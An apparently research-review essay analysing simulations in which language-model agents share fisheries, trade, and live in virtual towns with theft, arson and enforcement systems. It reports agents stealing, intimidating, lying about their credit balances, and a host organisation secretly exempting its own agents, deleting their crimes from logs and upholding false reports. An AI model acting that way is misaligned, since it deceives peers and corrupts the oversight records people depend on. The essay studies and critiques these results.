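All agents in those games followed the same constitution. In a follow-up study, Kumar and colleagues divided six agents into two hostile factions, Blue and Red, and hid who belonged to which. They enlarged the map to 8 by 8 squares and removed the Overseer. Agents could still steal and attack, but aggression now lowered the score only when it occurred within a faction, so robbing a rival carried no penalty.

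Blue kept the evolved constitution from the first study. Red started with the adversarial one, and a language model rewrote it over 30 generations. When the search rewarded Red only for its own score, Red's rules drifted from sabotage towards gathering and building. The researchers then rewarded Red for its lead over Blue, but Red still trailed in every generation, by 0.27 on average.

They describe Blue's constitution as resilient, but it did not protect Blue in another of their tests. A hand-written program of about 20 lines, which walked to the nearest opponent and attacked, killed every Blue agent by turn 8. Red's failure is therefore better evidence of a weak search for aggressive rules than of the strength of peaceful ones. In another run, both constitutions evolved, but Red's side could see what all six agents had done while Blue's saw only its own three, and Red finished 0.415 ahead.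 A ban on theft restrains the agents that read it but gives them little protection from agents that follow other rules.

Kumar and colleagues also evolved constitutions for a public goods game with punishment. One faction began with rules to contribute at least 60% of its tokens and punish persistent free riders, and the other with rules to contribute at most 15%. After 30 generations, both scored about 0.78. The researchers attribute this to free riders learning to avoid punishment. But the score rewards use of the shared pot and subtracts points for free riding within a faction, so the search would favour contributing even if nobody punished. Separating the two explanations would require a version without punishment. Most results in both games also come from single runs with two games per evaluation.

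### A number in the prompt

GovSim, the simulation in which five agents share a lake, is the main test of numerical caps. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and two equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. Most models ruined the resource within a month or two. The best model, GPT-4o, preserved it for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs.

The researchers suspected that agents were not considering what would happen if everyone behaved as they did. They borrowed the idea of universalisation from moral philosophy, which means judging an action by asking "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, "the shared resources will decrease next month". On average, groups survived four months longer, and their total harvest rose by 29 units.

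The sentence contains both a moral idea and a number that the program had calculated for the agent. A test by Piatti and colleagues had already hinted that the number mattered more. When models had to choose a catch on their own, none chose a sustainable one more than 30% of the time. The models that did better also made the resource last longer.

Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, confirmed that the universalisation sentence helps, but concluded that most of the improvement comes from its numerical instruction and not from universalisation itself. Across a wider set of prompts, those with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. In a further replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the agents receive the sentence, including its number, as they decide how much to harvest.

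The sentence is a prediction of what will happen above a certain catch, not an order to stay below it, so strictly speaking it isn't a rule. An agent that wanted to overfish could use the same number to do so. The sentence still helped, which suggests that many of these agents were over-harvesting at least partly because they miscalculated, not because they had decided to put themselves first.

If so, models that calculate better should have less need of an explicit limit. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) found that older models benefit significantly from explicit limits, while newer ones cope better when the limit is only implied. Models trained to reason also did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio et al. found that even a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 could sustain the resource, which only the largest models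 had managed in the original study.

Agents in GovSim talk after each harvest, so they can also agree on their own cap. In most conversations, they settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one. When Piatti and colleagues prevented four of the better models from talking, over-harvesting rose by 22%. The agents had no way to fine one another, and only about 1% of what they said was an excuse or a rebuke.

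An agreement like this may weaken when someone joins who did not help make it. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a norm before a newcomer joined. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and did not know what the others had agreed. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%, a difference of three runs out of 15 that could easily be chance, but equality between the agents also fell, from 94 to 72 on a 100-point scale. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others discussed the problem with it.

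### A cap the villagers vote on

Gupta and colleagues built a fishing-village game that includes both making a rule and enforcing it. They ran one version with simple rule-based agents and another with language-model agents. Every round has the same five steps.

| Step | Rule-based agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Fish at a stored level of effort | Read their own strategy and the village policy, then choose an effort from 0 to 1 |
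| Monitoring | Sometimes inspect one villager at random | Read a summary of how hard a few villagers fished and how they fared |
| Punishment | May punish a villager whose catch exceeded the cap | Name one villager to punish, or nobody |
| Imitation | Tend to copy villagers who are better off | See who is doing well, but copy nothing automatically |
| Proposal and vote | Each proposes a cap, and the median becomes the rule | Each writes a policy, and all vote on the exact wording |

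An agent's wealth then changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth + catch − food eaten − cost of punishing (if it punished) − penalty (if it was punished)

In the rule-based version, the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds. Cooperation then fell quickly, and the lake emptied sooner than in villages that kept punishment. The penalty was 10 or 14 units of wealth. If a villager catches 5% of the stock at full effort, as in the earlier worked example, even the smaller penalty would cancel out a first-round catch of 9.8 fish.

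The published parameters for this test set the cost of punishing at 0, so a villager saved nothing by leaving it to others. The more important limitation is that Gupta and colleagues did not repeat the test with language models. The rule-based agents respond to punishment because villagers who lose wealth attract fewer imitators, so the test doesn't show whether a language model that reads about a penalty would fish less. The researchers also don't report how often their language-model agents punished anyone.

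The vote and imitation were tested on language models by removing one or both. Each row below averages 180 runs with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. A run ends after 50 rounds, or earlier if the lake collapses or any villager starves.

| What the agents could do | Average survival, in rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither vote nor see how others fared | 16.2 |
| See how others fared, but not vote | 17.6 |
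| Vote, but not see how others fared | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23.0 (calculated from the overall average) |

Voting on a shared policy helped much more than seeing who was doing well, and combining the two seems to have worked slightly worse than voting alone. An overfishing villager looks successful until the lake runs down, so it sets a bad example. But the benefit of voting depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o villages lasted 16.7 rounds on average, about the same as the villages with neither, while the other two models' villages averaged 32.3.

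DeepSeek-R1's villages often reached the 50-round limit, while GPT-4o's typically ended at around round 30. The wording of the policies suggests one reason. Both models began by proposing full effort, mistakenly believing this would preserve the lake. In the examples Gupta and colleagues print from the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1 had cut the target to 0.6 by round 10. GPT-4o proposed 0.9 or lower in round 10, 0.8 or lower in round 20, and reached 0.6 only in round 30. With the numbers from the earlier worked example, any shared effort above 0.75 drives the rich lake towards zero, so GPT-4o's village spent at least 20 rounds under a cap too loose to protect the lake.

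Gupta and colleagues instead describe GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as more conservative or altruistic, partly because their later catches were small. A depleted lake could also explain the small catches, since a catch is proportional to the stock.

In the harsh environment, Gupta and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did better when the agents started with altruistic strategies, such as preserving the lake for future generations. Smaller models collapsed early whichever strategies they started with. A principle of restraint doesn't specify how much to fish, and in the rich environment, altruistic villagers running smaller models sometimes fished too little and starved.

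### Laws written as programs

A village policy in that game is a sentence that each agent interprets for itself. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents write their laws as short Python programs instead. Five agents share GovSim's lake for 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units of fish a round to survive. After the harvest, they discuss the problem and propose laws. A checker tests each law on a copy of the game and returns faulty ones for repair. The agents then vote, and any law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round.

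A law can cap catches, set the share of any excess that the program takes back, move resources between agents or to and from a common treasury, or expel a member. The program enforces a cap once it has passed, so no agent has to spend resources on enforcement. This removes second-order free riding, in which agents benefit from enforcement but leave others to do it.

Rehm ran eight models, five times each, in three environments. The main measure is whether the group completes all 12 rounds without anybody starving. Expelled agents don't count as starved.

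| Environment | Sustainable catch per round, once the lake stops shrinking | Needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The gain under abundance is nine more successful runs out of 40. This would be statistically significant as a single comparison (p = 0.035), but not after Rehm's correction for six comparisons (p = 0.21). The change varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 went from three to one.

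Under abundance, laws barely changed average over-harvesting, with groups taking more than the sustainable catch in about 21% of rounds without laws and 20% with them. But the effect went in opposite directions for different models. Groups running Haiku over-harvested in every round without laws and in 47% of rounds with them, while for Mistral Small the share rose from 23% to 50%.

Agents often voted the laws down. Of 2,171 valid proposals in the main runs, 531 passed.

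| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch cap | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, with the expelled agents named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Expulsion that would take effect only later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Expulsion here mostly serves to reduce the number of agents sharing the lake, not to punish over-harvesting. Under fatal scarcity, the lake can sustain 28 units a round, enough for four agents. Rehm argues that the groups failed because they rejected draft laws of their own that could have saved them. But 91 of the 118 laws that named agents for expulsion in this environment would have removed at least two members at once, so voters may have had good reason to reject many of them. When Rehm let one agent pass laws without a vote, every expulsion law passed, but only 15% of groups succeeded.

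Two other changes helped more, each raising the success rate under fatal scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%. When the models could reason at length, all of the successful groups had shrunk. When the treasury started with 100 units, all five agents survived in ten of the eleven successes. The treasury could cover the lake's entire shortfall of 7 units per round if the agents passed a law to share out its units.

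To find out why expulsion laws failed, Rehm took one law from a game and asked models to vote on slightly different versions. The law got 8.3% of votes when it would expel an agent immediately and the ballot named that agent. Support rose to 54.7% when the expulsion was delayed to a later round and the ballot named nobody. Two thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their explanations, so the higher support was not simply due to voters missing it. Most of the effect came from the delay, since an immediate expulsion got only 15% of votes even when the ballot described the target as "1 agent".

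Agents were also more likely to support laws that spared them. Nearly all the expulsion laws set a criterion instead of naming an agent, and the test run showed whom each law would expel. Under fatal scarcity without extended reasoning, agents voted for laws they had written 66% of the time when the law would expel only others and 19% when it would expel them.

### Rules that changed actions and rules that changed words

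General rules sometimes affected behaviour at least as much as specific ones. In another of Rehm's tests, the agents voted on a law to expel one named agent from a lake that could not feed everyone. With a note about duty to the community at the top of the prompt, 91% of the named agents voted for their own expulsion. With a note about self-interest, 2.5% did. Neither note told them how to vote, but the ballot offered only yes or no. An agent told to be helpful on Kumar and colleagues' map, by contrast, had to choose among nine kinds of action. General principles seem to work when the available choices make their meaning obvious, while in other cases agents need a rule that states the action or number.

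The agents' answers about ethics barely changed. Rehm asked them on the same ballots whether they saw any morally relevant cost, and more than 90% said yes in all 12 versions of the prompt. Agents that expressed concern were therefore not much less likely to vote for the expulsion. However, these were single answers to a described situation, and the votes had no consequences for the voters.

Some of the adopted rules could not change anything, even if the agents sincerely supported them. By round 40, DeepSeek-R1's villagers in Gupta and colleagues' game were proposing that everyone pay part of their wealth into a common fund, but the game had no action for doing so. Rehm's programs avoid this problem because the checker rejects any law that the game can't carry out. Even so, only 24 of the 66 delayed expulsion laws that passed were in games where anyone was later expelled. The number of rules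 a group adopts is therefore a poor measure of how it governs itself, and it is better to compare how much its members take before and after a rule comes into force.

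## Prevention and punishment in simulated towns

Rehm's program enforced the catch caps that agents passed. This is prevention, which makes a forbidden action impossible, whereas deterrence penalises the action afterwards. In 2026, researchers compared the two in a simulated town where agents had homes, money and many ways to help or harm their neighbours.

### Emergence World: laws without enforcement

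*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) runs ten language-model agents for 15 days in a town with more than 40 locations. Each agent has a role, such as explorer or resource strategist, and a memory that lasts from day to day. It acts through more than 120 tools, which are commands for actions such as walking, talking, voting and paying.

An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. To recharge, it has to go home and spend credits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. With 70% approval, the agents can also amend the town's constitution or remove an agent.

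Four of the tools let agents punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. A thief takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits, and both the victim and any bystanders know who did it. The prompt describes stealing as illegal and violence as criminal, and the tool descriptions include similar warnings, but agents can ignore them. The town's police station accepts complaints, but they have no consequences.

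Agents receive some encouragement along with the warnings. The prompt lists punching and intimidation, alongside kissing and hugging, as ways to raise an agent's "Influence". The description of arson recommends it only for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

Researchers at Emergence AI ran five towns that differed only in the models behind the agents. The crime totals below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's announcement of the results.

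| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead within four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

Each row describes one run. The researchers ran every town several times and found that the numbers varied but the overall outcome did not. The total for the mixed town is doubtful, because the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. Of those crimes, only 24 were thefts, 55 were arson, and the rest were violence or threats. Two agents running Gemini committed 216 of the 237.

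In the Grok town, fighting began within hours. An agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, who punched back. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and then stole its credits. Anchor replied, "Thief! Return double or face town-wide conflict bounty on YOU!" So at least one agent treated the theft as a wrong that required repayment, although it had no court to turn to. The Claude agents spent their first day passing laws, including a tax on inaction. They later cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour.

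### What killed the agents

News reports presented the crimes and the deaths together. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, mentioned Grok's crimes and its extinction in the same headline. Desmarais, in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, wrote that Grok's crimes led to instability before all its agents died. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* gave survival as the motive. A reader could easily conclude that the agents stole to stay alive and then destroyed one another.

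Agents in this town die only if they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them, so no crime can kill anyone directly. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) examined the published logs and concluded that the deaths appeared to come from lack of energy, and that crime had brought the criminals nothing of value. Agents had died while still holding credits because they stopped recharging. A possible example is a Grok agent that had about 15 credits and kept telling others it was dying and needed a credit, but never recharged. Akkil and colleagues classify this case as deception.

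The totals by town are consistent with this. The Gemini town had by far the most crime but no deaths, while the GPT-5-mini town died out after two crimes. Desmarais and Angelo both report the GPT-5-mini result, which is hard to reconcile with their headlines. At least one agent died in a different way, when Mira, in the mixed town, cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

Crime could still have contributed indirectly. Theft leaves the victim with fewer credits for recharging, and a fire closes a building for four hours, which could keep an agent from recharging at home. The claim that crime brought nothing of value is also too strong for theft, since the thief did receive the stolen credits and could have bought energy with them. The claim makes more sense as a description of what happened, because many agents never spent their credits.

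Agents may also have punched others to raise their own Influence, but this motive can't be identified from the logs. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, Influence had no effect in the original town, but agents read in their prompt that they needed it and that punching someone would raise it.

### A Claude agent turns to theft

Emergence AI reported that Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town. The company suggested that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift.

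Kade, whose role was risk researcher, was the only one of the two Claude agents in the mixed town to commit any crimes. Flora, which ran Gemini in this town, had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. On day 10, Kade intimidated Flora and then stole from it twice. Those were Kade's only crimes in 4,122 actions.

Retaliation explains Kade's thefts at least as well as a learned norm does. If Kade had picked up the habit of stealing from its neighbours, it would likely have stolen from others too, but it robbed only the agent that had burned its home. One could even see the thefts as a fine that Kade collected because the police did nothing. The Claude-only town had no arsonist, so its clean record doesn't show how Claude agents would react to one.

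The numbers are also too small to establish a change. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude-only town without committing a crime. At its mixed-town rate, it would have committed about 1.3 crimes in that many actions, with roughly a one-in-four chance of committing none. The chance of none was actually higher, because all three of its mixed-town crimes belonged to a single episode.

Grok agents changed in the opposite direction. Crimes made up 4.6% of their actions in the Grok town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to calmer neighbours. However, Grok ran only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, and those roles may have been less prone to crime anyway.

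### CoordX World: refusing a crime or punishing it

Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied what would happen if such a town enforced its rules. Emergence AI had not released the program, so the researchers built their own version, CoordX World, from the published prompts, profiles and logs. It has the same ten characters but only 39 tools, and each run lasts two or three simulated days. All the agents run a newer Grok model, because agents in the original Grok town had turned violent and the researchers wanted a difficult test.

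The three researchers have a stake in the result. Two of them designed the CoordX protocol, which keeps a signed record of agents' actions, and all three designed the rule-checking software that works with it. To limit bias from this, they registered their hypotheses before each study and published every run.

The first three studies compared towns without enforcement to towns with one of three systems.

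- With prevention, the program checks every action before it takes effect and refuses the four crimes.
- With uncertain proof, crimes go ahead, but a victim or witness can report them. The program decides at random whether a report succeeds, using the rates at which police in New South Wales, Australia, take legal action. These range from 49% for intimidation to 6.5% for arson. If the report succeeds, the program penalises the offender at once.
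- With certain proof, every action leaves a signed entry in a shared record, so a report succeeds whenever the crime really happened.

The prompt told agents truthfully which system was in force.

The first study had three runs of each version. In the towns with prevention, the program refused 87 attempted crimes and none took place. Even so, one of the three towns collapsed and only 15 of the 30 agents survived, compared with 12 of 30 in the towns without enforcement. These runs are better evidence about what caused the deaths than the original logs, because the researchers removed crime altogether and half of the agents still ran out of energy.

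The researchers also tried letting agents commit a limited number of each crime. In one of these towns, agents used up their allowance for intimidation and then started punching. Recording every action without blocking or punishing any made no meaningful difference.

For the second study, the researchers made recharging automatic for agents with credits, and they rewarded crime. A punch or threat now earned 80 Influence, which affected an agent's wages, and a theft could bring up to 40 credits. Each row below is the total for five three-day runs.

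| System | Crimes | By Anchor | By the other nine agents | Reports | Successful reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Uncertain proof | 267 | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Certain proof | 260 | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows zero crimes because the program refused every attempt, as it would have for any model. The number of attempts is better evidence of how the agents behaved. The program refused 37 attempts in this study, far fewer than the 191 crimes in the towns without enforcement. In the first study, it refused 87 attempts, more than the 37 crimes in the towns without enforcement. The two studies therefore don't consistently show that agents lose interest in crimes they can't commit.

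Towns under each form of deterrence had more crimes in total than towns with no enforcement. This could easily be chance, since the five towns with certain proof had from 2 to 123 crimes each under identical rules.

### Anchor and its neighbours

The total mostly reflects the behavior of one agent, Anchor. Anchor's profile includes the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and lists physical confrontations among its methods. With the same profile, Anchor committed only three crimes in the original mixed town, where it ran on Gemini. Anchor committed more crimes under deterrence, while the other nine agents' total fell from 39 to 18 with uncertain proof and to 9 with certain proof.

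Few of the nine can have learned from being punished, because the certain-proof towns had only 11 successful reports in total. If deterrence restrained these agents, it was probably because they read in the prompt that a reported crime would always be proven. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it.

Other work suggests that language models do respond to announced penalties. *Law in Silico* (2025) describes a simulated society in which language-model agents live under laws. Agents making a single decision committed fewer crimes when they perceived the punishment as more severe. Because these agents never had to act after being punished, the result covers only the threat of punishment. In CoordX World, Anchor read the same warnings as its neighbours, along with a profile that called for conflict.

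### Reporting, and what happened to those who reported

Deterrence had little chance to work in the second study because victims and witnesses rarely reported crimes. They made 43 reports for 267 crimes with uncertain proof (16%) and 11 for 260 with certain proof (4%). Agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime. For the third study, the researchers let agents report from anywhere and ran each form of deterrence five more times, for two days.

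| | Uncertain proof | Certain proof |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes by agents other than Anchor | 28 | 11 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Successful reports | 21 | 36 |
| Penalties followed by another crime by the same agent | 18 of 21 | 31 of 36 |
| Later crimes against agents that had reported the offender | 15 | 17 |

Agents now reported about a third of crimes under both systems. The researchers had paired the runs in advance, and the certain-proof run had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs. If the two systems were equally good, the certain-proof run would still have fewer crimes in at least four pairs about 19% of the time.

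The third study had no towns without enforcement, so its results can only be compared with those from the unenforced towns in the second study. Those towns averaged 12.7 crimes a day, while towns in the third study averaged 15.4 with uncertain proof and 11.8 with certain proof. Excluding Anchor, the averages were 2.6, 2.8 and 1.1, respectively. Among the other nine agents, crime was therefore lower with certain proof than without enforcement in both studies, but it was lower with uncertain proof only in the second.

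Penalties had no visible effect on the agents that received them. Half of the time, the offender committed its next crime within a game hour, which usually means by its next turn, since each agent takes one turn per game hour. Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties, and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict rather than as a deterrent.

An agent that weighed the gains from crime against the penalties would not have stopped either. The researchers estimated that an offender gained 80 Influence from a threat and lost 210 from a successful report. With certain proof, agents would have had to report more than 38% of threats to make them unprofitable, and they reported about 33% of crimes. With uncertain proof, the break-even rate was about 78%. These studies therefore don't test a penalty large enough to make crime unprofitable. A larger penalty might not have changed Anchor's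 behaviour, since crime did not clearly fall in the second study when the researchers switched off the effects of Influence.

The penalty also left the offender free to act. Human courts can imprison people, which prevents further crimes whether or not prison frightens them. In CoordX World, a short suspension after each successful report would have both punished offenders and temporarily prevented further offenses. It would have stopped Anchor for a while even if Anchor did not care about penalties.

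Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that offenders took revenge on agents that reported them. In the second study, offenders committed 61 crimes against agents that had successfully reported them, 28 under uncertain proof and 33 under certain proof. Such revenge would resemble the retaliation in Nikiforakis's experiments with people.

The number of crimes against reporters doesn't by itself establish retaliation as the motive. Anchor had up to nine possible victims, so if it had chosen them at random, about 11% of its crimes would have been against any one of them. Under the four sets of conditions, 10% to 14% of all crimes were against reporters. One town accounted for 25 of the 33 cases under certain proof in the second study, which looks more like a feud. Identifying retaliation would require comparing how often the offender attacked the same agent before and after the report.

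Whatever the motive, the agents that reported crimes remained exposed to the offender. The second-order problem therefore persists even when filing a report takes no effort or resources, because only the reporter risks another attack.

### Mediators, courts and contracts

Two studies outside the towns compare a wider range of systems. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a market with 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3. Each agent can make one of three goods, losing 1 unit of utility each time, but gains utility only from consuming the other two, at 3 units each, so it has to trade. An agent can respond to an offer by taking the goods without handing over its own. This resembles theft because the victim agreed only to an exchange.

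The market ran for 200 rounds. The researchers added programmed cheats from round 51 until they made up 16 of the 34 agents. They tested each of eight systems once.

| System | Average gain of an honest agent, 200 rounds | Gain in the first 50 rounds, before the cheats arrived |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator completes both sides of a trade | 1,556 | 359 |
| Agents can cut ties and form new ones | 1,352 | 339 |
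| A regulator fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 | 318 |
| Conversation only | 1,209 | 318 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 | 271 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 | 283 |
| A court hears complaints | 852 | 206 |
| Agents pay to punish one another | 685 | 189 |

The mediator prevents cheating when both agents hand a trade over to it. Costly punishment removes 3 units from the target for every unit the punisher spends, as in many experiments with people. A complaint to the court costs 1 unit, and a guilty agent pays 5, of which the victim gets 3. Ng and Shen draw the principle of "prevention over punishment" from their results.

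Second-order free riding, their explanation for the poor result of costly punishment, can't fully account for it. If nobody had paid to punish anyone, the market would have worked as it did with conversation only, and honest agents would have gained about 1,209 instead of 685. Either agents did pay, destroying 4 units for every unit they spent, or the threat of punishment discouraged trade. The same objection applies to the court, which they describe as seldom used. Both systems were far behind before the first programmed cheat arrived, so the gap can't be mainly due to differences in resistance to cheats.

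The regulator's result also complicates the principle. When it detects cheating, it automatically issues a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 units, and finally a three-round suspension. All of these except the suspension are punishments, yet honest agents gained slightly more with the regulator than with conversation alone, and shared the gains more equally than with a mediator. Unlike in the two worst systems, no agent has to pay for enforcement or ask for it. However, each system was run only once, so a difference as small as that between 1,288 and 1,209 means little.

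*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds data from six models playing four short games. One is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets 0. The scores below are scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone cheats and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users switch to whichever models earn more.

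| What players could use | Average score | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| The partner's past behaviour towards others | 0.23 to 0.32 | – |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| A contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A mediator might cooperate for both players if both use it, but cheat on behalf of a player that uses it alone. A player that stays out can then expect only 1 point from cheating, instead of the 2 it would get by joining. A contract changes the payoffs. If both players agree that a cheater must give the other player 2 points, cheating a cooperator leaves a player with 1 point, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

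Tewolde and colleagues did not test costly punishment, but their contracts come close to deterrence in which cheating is always proven. Agents can still cheat, but the program collects the payment every time they do. Contracts did best in the initial population, so this study does not support the idea that prevention generally beats punishment. Contracts and mediators are alike in that the program reliably carries them out once the agents have agreed to them.

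Contracts did much worse in Ng and Shen's market, where agents had to negotiate and sign one for each trade. Even a certain penalty can fail if it is too small or too much trouble to arrange. The agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk, and breached 21% of the contracts that came due.

These experiments favour enforcement that doesn't depend on agents reporting, paying or caring about a penalty. Prevention depends on none of these. Automatic penalties depend only on agents caring, so they may be enough for agents that take penalties into account, but they failed with Anchor. Punishment by other agents did worst in the market, but the comparison was uneven because the mediator was free and the punishments were not.

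### What prevention requires

A program can block an action only if someone has specified it in advance and the program can detect it. In CoordX World this was easy, because the crimes were four separate tools with names like "steal". In Kimbrough's experiments with people, the same mouse movement was theft in one group and half of a trade in another, so a program that blocked it would have stopped both. A ban on stealing would also stop victims from taking back their own goods, and would have stopped Kade's thefts from the arsonist.

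Agents can also do harm with permitted actions, most obviously through speech. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. Akkil and colleagues found 18 cases there in which an agent asked for credits, claiming to have run out, when the town's records showed that it still had some. An agent that gives credits in response consents to the transfer, so this is not theft as defined here, but the giver still loses credits.

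A program could check a claim about a balance against the records, but most lies are harder to verify, so the researchers had another language model look for deception. Of its 28 accusations in the mixed town, they confirmed 12, found 7 to be wrong, and could not check the other 9. Some of the mistaken accusations, in the mixed town and elsewhere, were against agents that had truthfully reported a theft or a fire, so a system that silenced every suspected liar would have silenced some victims.

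The mediator in Ng and Shen's market had the same weakness. Ng and Shen repeatedly rewrote the instructions of hostile language-model agents to find the most damaging attack, which turned out to combine gossip with trade offers meant to waste other agents' time. A hostile agent would mention a real trade and then claim that the partner was saving its best deals for someone else. Honest agents could look up the trade but not the partner's intentions. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. The mediator could guarantee a trade once two agents agreed to it, but it could not make them trust each other enough to begin. Honest agents' total gains fell by only 13%.

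Prevention also depends on who runs the checks. In their fourth study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that a central host protected other organisations' agents only while the host was honest. A list of forbidden actions must also be complete, or agents may switch from one harm to another, as they did from intimidation to punching.

Finally, a ban may block actions that people would want to allow. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) simulates a town with traffic lights, where agents may break a rule only if doing so seems necessary and proportionate and there is no lawful alternative. In one scenario, agents fleeing a fire cross on red but do not take an unattended bicycle. A program that blocked every crossing on red would stop jaywalkers, but it would also trap the agents fleeing the fire unless it made an exception for emergencies and could recognise them.

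## What the counts of theft and punishment can show

Two simulated towns with equally aggressive agents can have very different crime totals, even though the programs behind them log every theft, punch and fire. The total also depends on how long the town ran, how many agents were alive, how often they had somebody to rob and which acts the researchers counted.

### Crimes per agent-day

News reports about Emergence World mostly gave totals. DigiconAsia called Gemini's 683 violations "the highest among the models", and Fortune (2026) reported that the Grok town had 183 crimes and died out within four days. Gizmodo, however, noted that the Gemini town had run for 15 days.

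An agent-day is one agent alive for one day. The rate is then

crimes per agent-day = crimes / total days lived by all the agents

The ten Gemini agents committed 3.7 times as many crimes as the ten Grok agents, but their rate per agent-day was probably no higher. All ten Gemini agents lived for 15 days, so they committed 4.6 crimes per agent-day over 150 agent-days. The Grok agents lived at most 40 agent-days over four days, so their rate was at least 4.6. If they died at a steady pace over those four days, they lived about 20 agent-days and their rate was about 9.

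The paper by Akkil and colleagues makes the comparison less certain. Its daily record lists violations in the Grok town on six dates, so the town may have lasted a little longer than four days. If all ten agents had lived through all six dates, the rate would be 3.1, against 4.0 for Gemini over its 17 dates. The paper also gives crimes as a share of actions, 5.3% for Gemini and 4.6% for Grok. None of these figures shows a gap as large as the one in the totals, and which town was worse depends on the figure used.

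Whether crime is measured per day or per action matters more for GPT-5-mini. Its agents committed two crimes in at most 70 agent-days. Gemini's crime rate was up to 160 times theirs per agent-day, but only about 13 times theirs per action. GPT-5-mini's agents probably took very few actions of any kind, which would partly explain why they committed so few crimes.

Deaths can also make a violent town look peaceful. Hyland-Wood and colleagues' first study had three baseline towns, which had no enforcement and no signed record of actions. The town where seven agents survived had 33 crimes, while the two that collapsed had four in total.

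### Attempts, completed acts and opportunities

The number of completed crimes depends on what the program allows as well as on what agents attempt. In their fourth study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations, one of which ran the program that refused crimes. When that organisation was honest, the program refused all 69 attempts. When it secretly let its own agents through, they committed 71 crimes and the program refused 6 attempts, so total attempts rose only from 69 to 77.

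Counting attempts also has a drawback, since an agent may repeat an action because the program refused it. In another version of that study, one run had 93 refused attempts and the other four had between 4 and 14 each.

The count of offences also depends on which records are used. The dishonest organisation deleted its agents' 71 crimes from the official log and upheld 55 false reports of intimidation against innocent agents. A count based on upheld reports would therefore have shown 55 crimes, all attributed to innocent agents.

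Agents also need a chance to offend. In Emergence World, a thief has to be near its victim, and the victim has to have credits. A fairer measure of agents' inclination to steal is

rate per opportunity = attempts / turns on which an attempt was possible

When food was plentiful in *TerraLingua*, agents were more aggressive but also met more often. Dividing the number of aggressive acts by the number of meetings would show whether each meeting was more likely to turn violent.

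An agent has an opportunity to punish when it sees an offence and can penalise it. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, GPT-4o agents had no free riders to punish, so their rate of punishing free riders was undefined rather than zero.

A rate has to divide acts by the opportunities for those same acts. In one of the towns with a dishonest host, agents of the honest organisations filed 3.5 complaints on the second day for every crime they suffered. The researchers had counted complaints from witnesses but divided only by crimes against the honest organisations' own agents.

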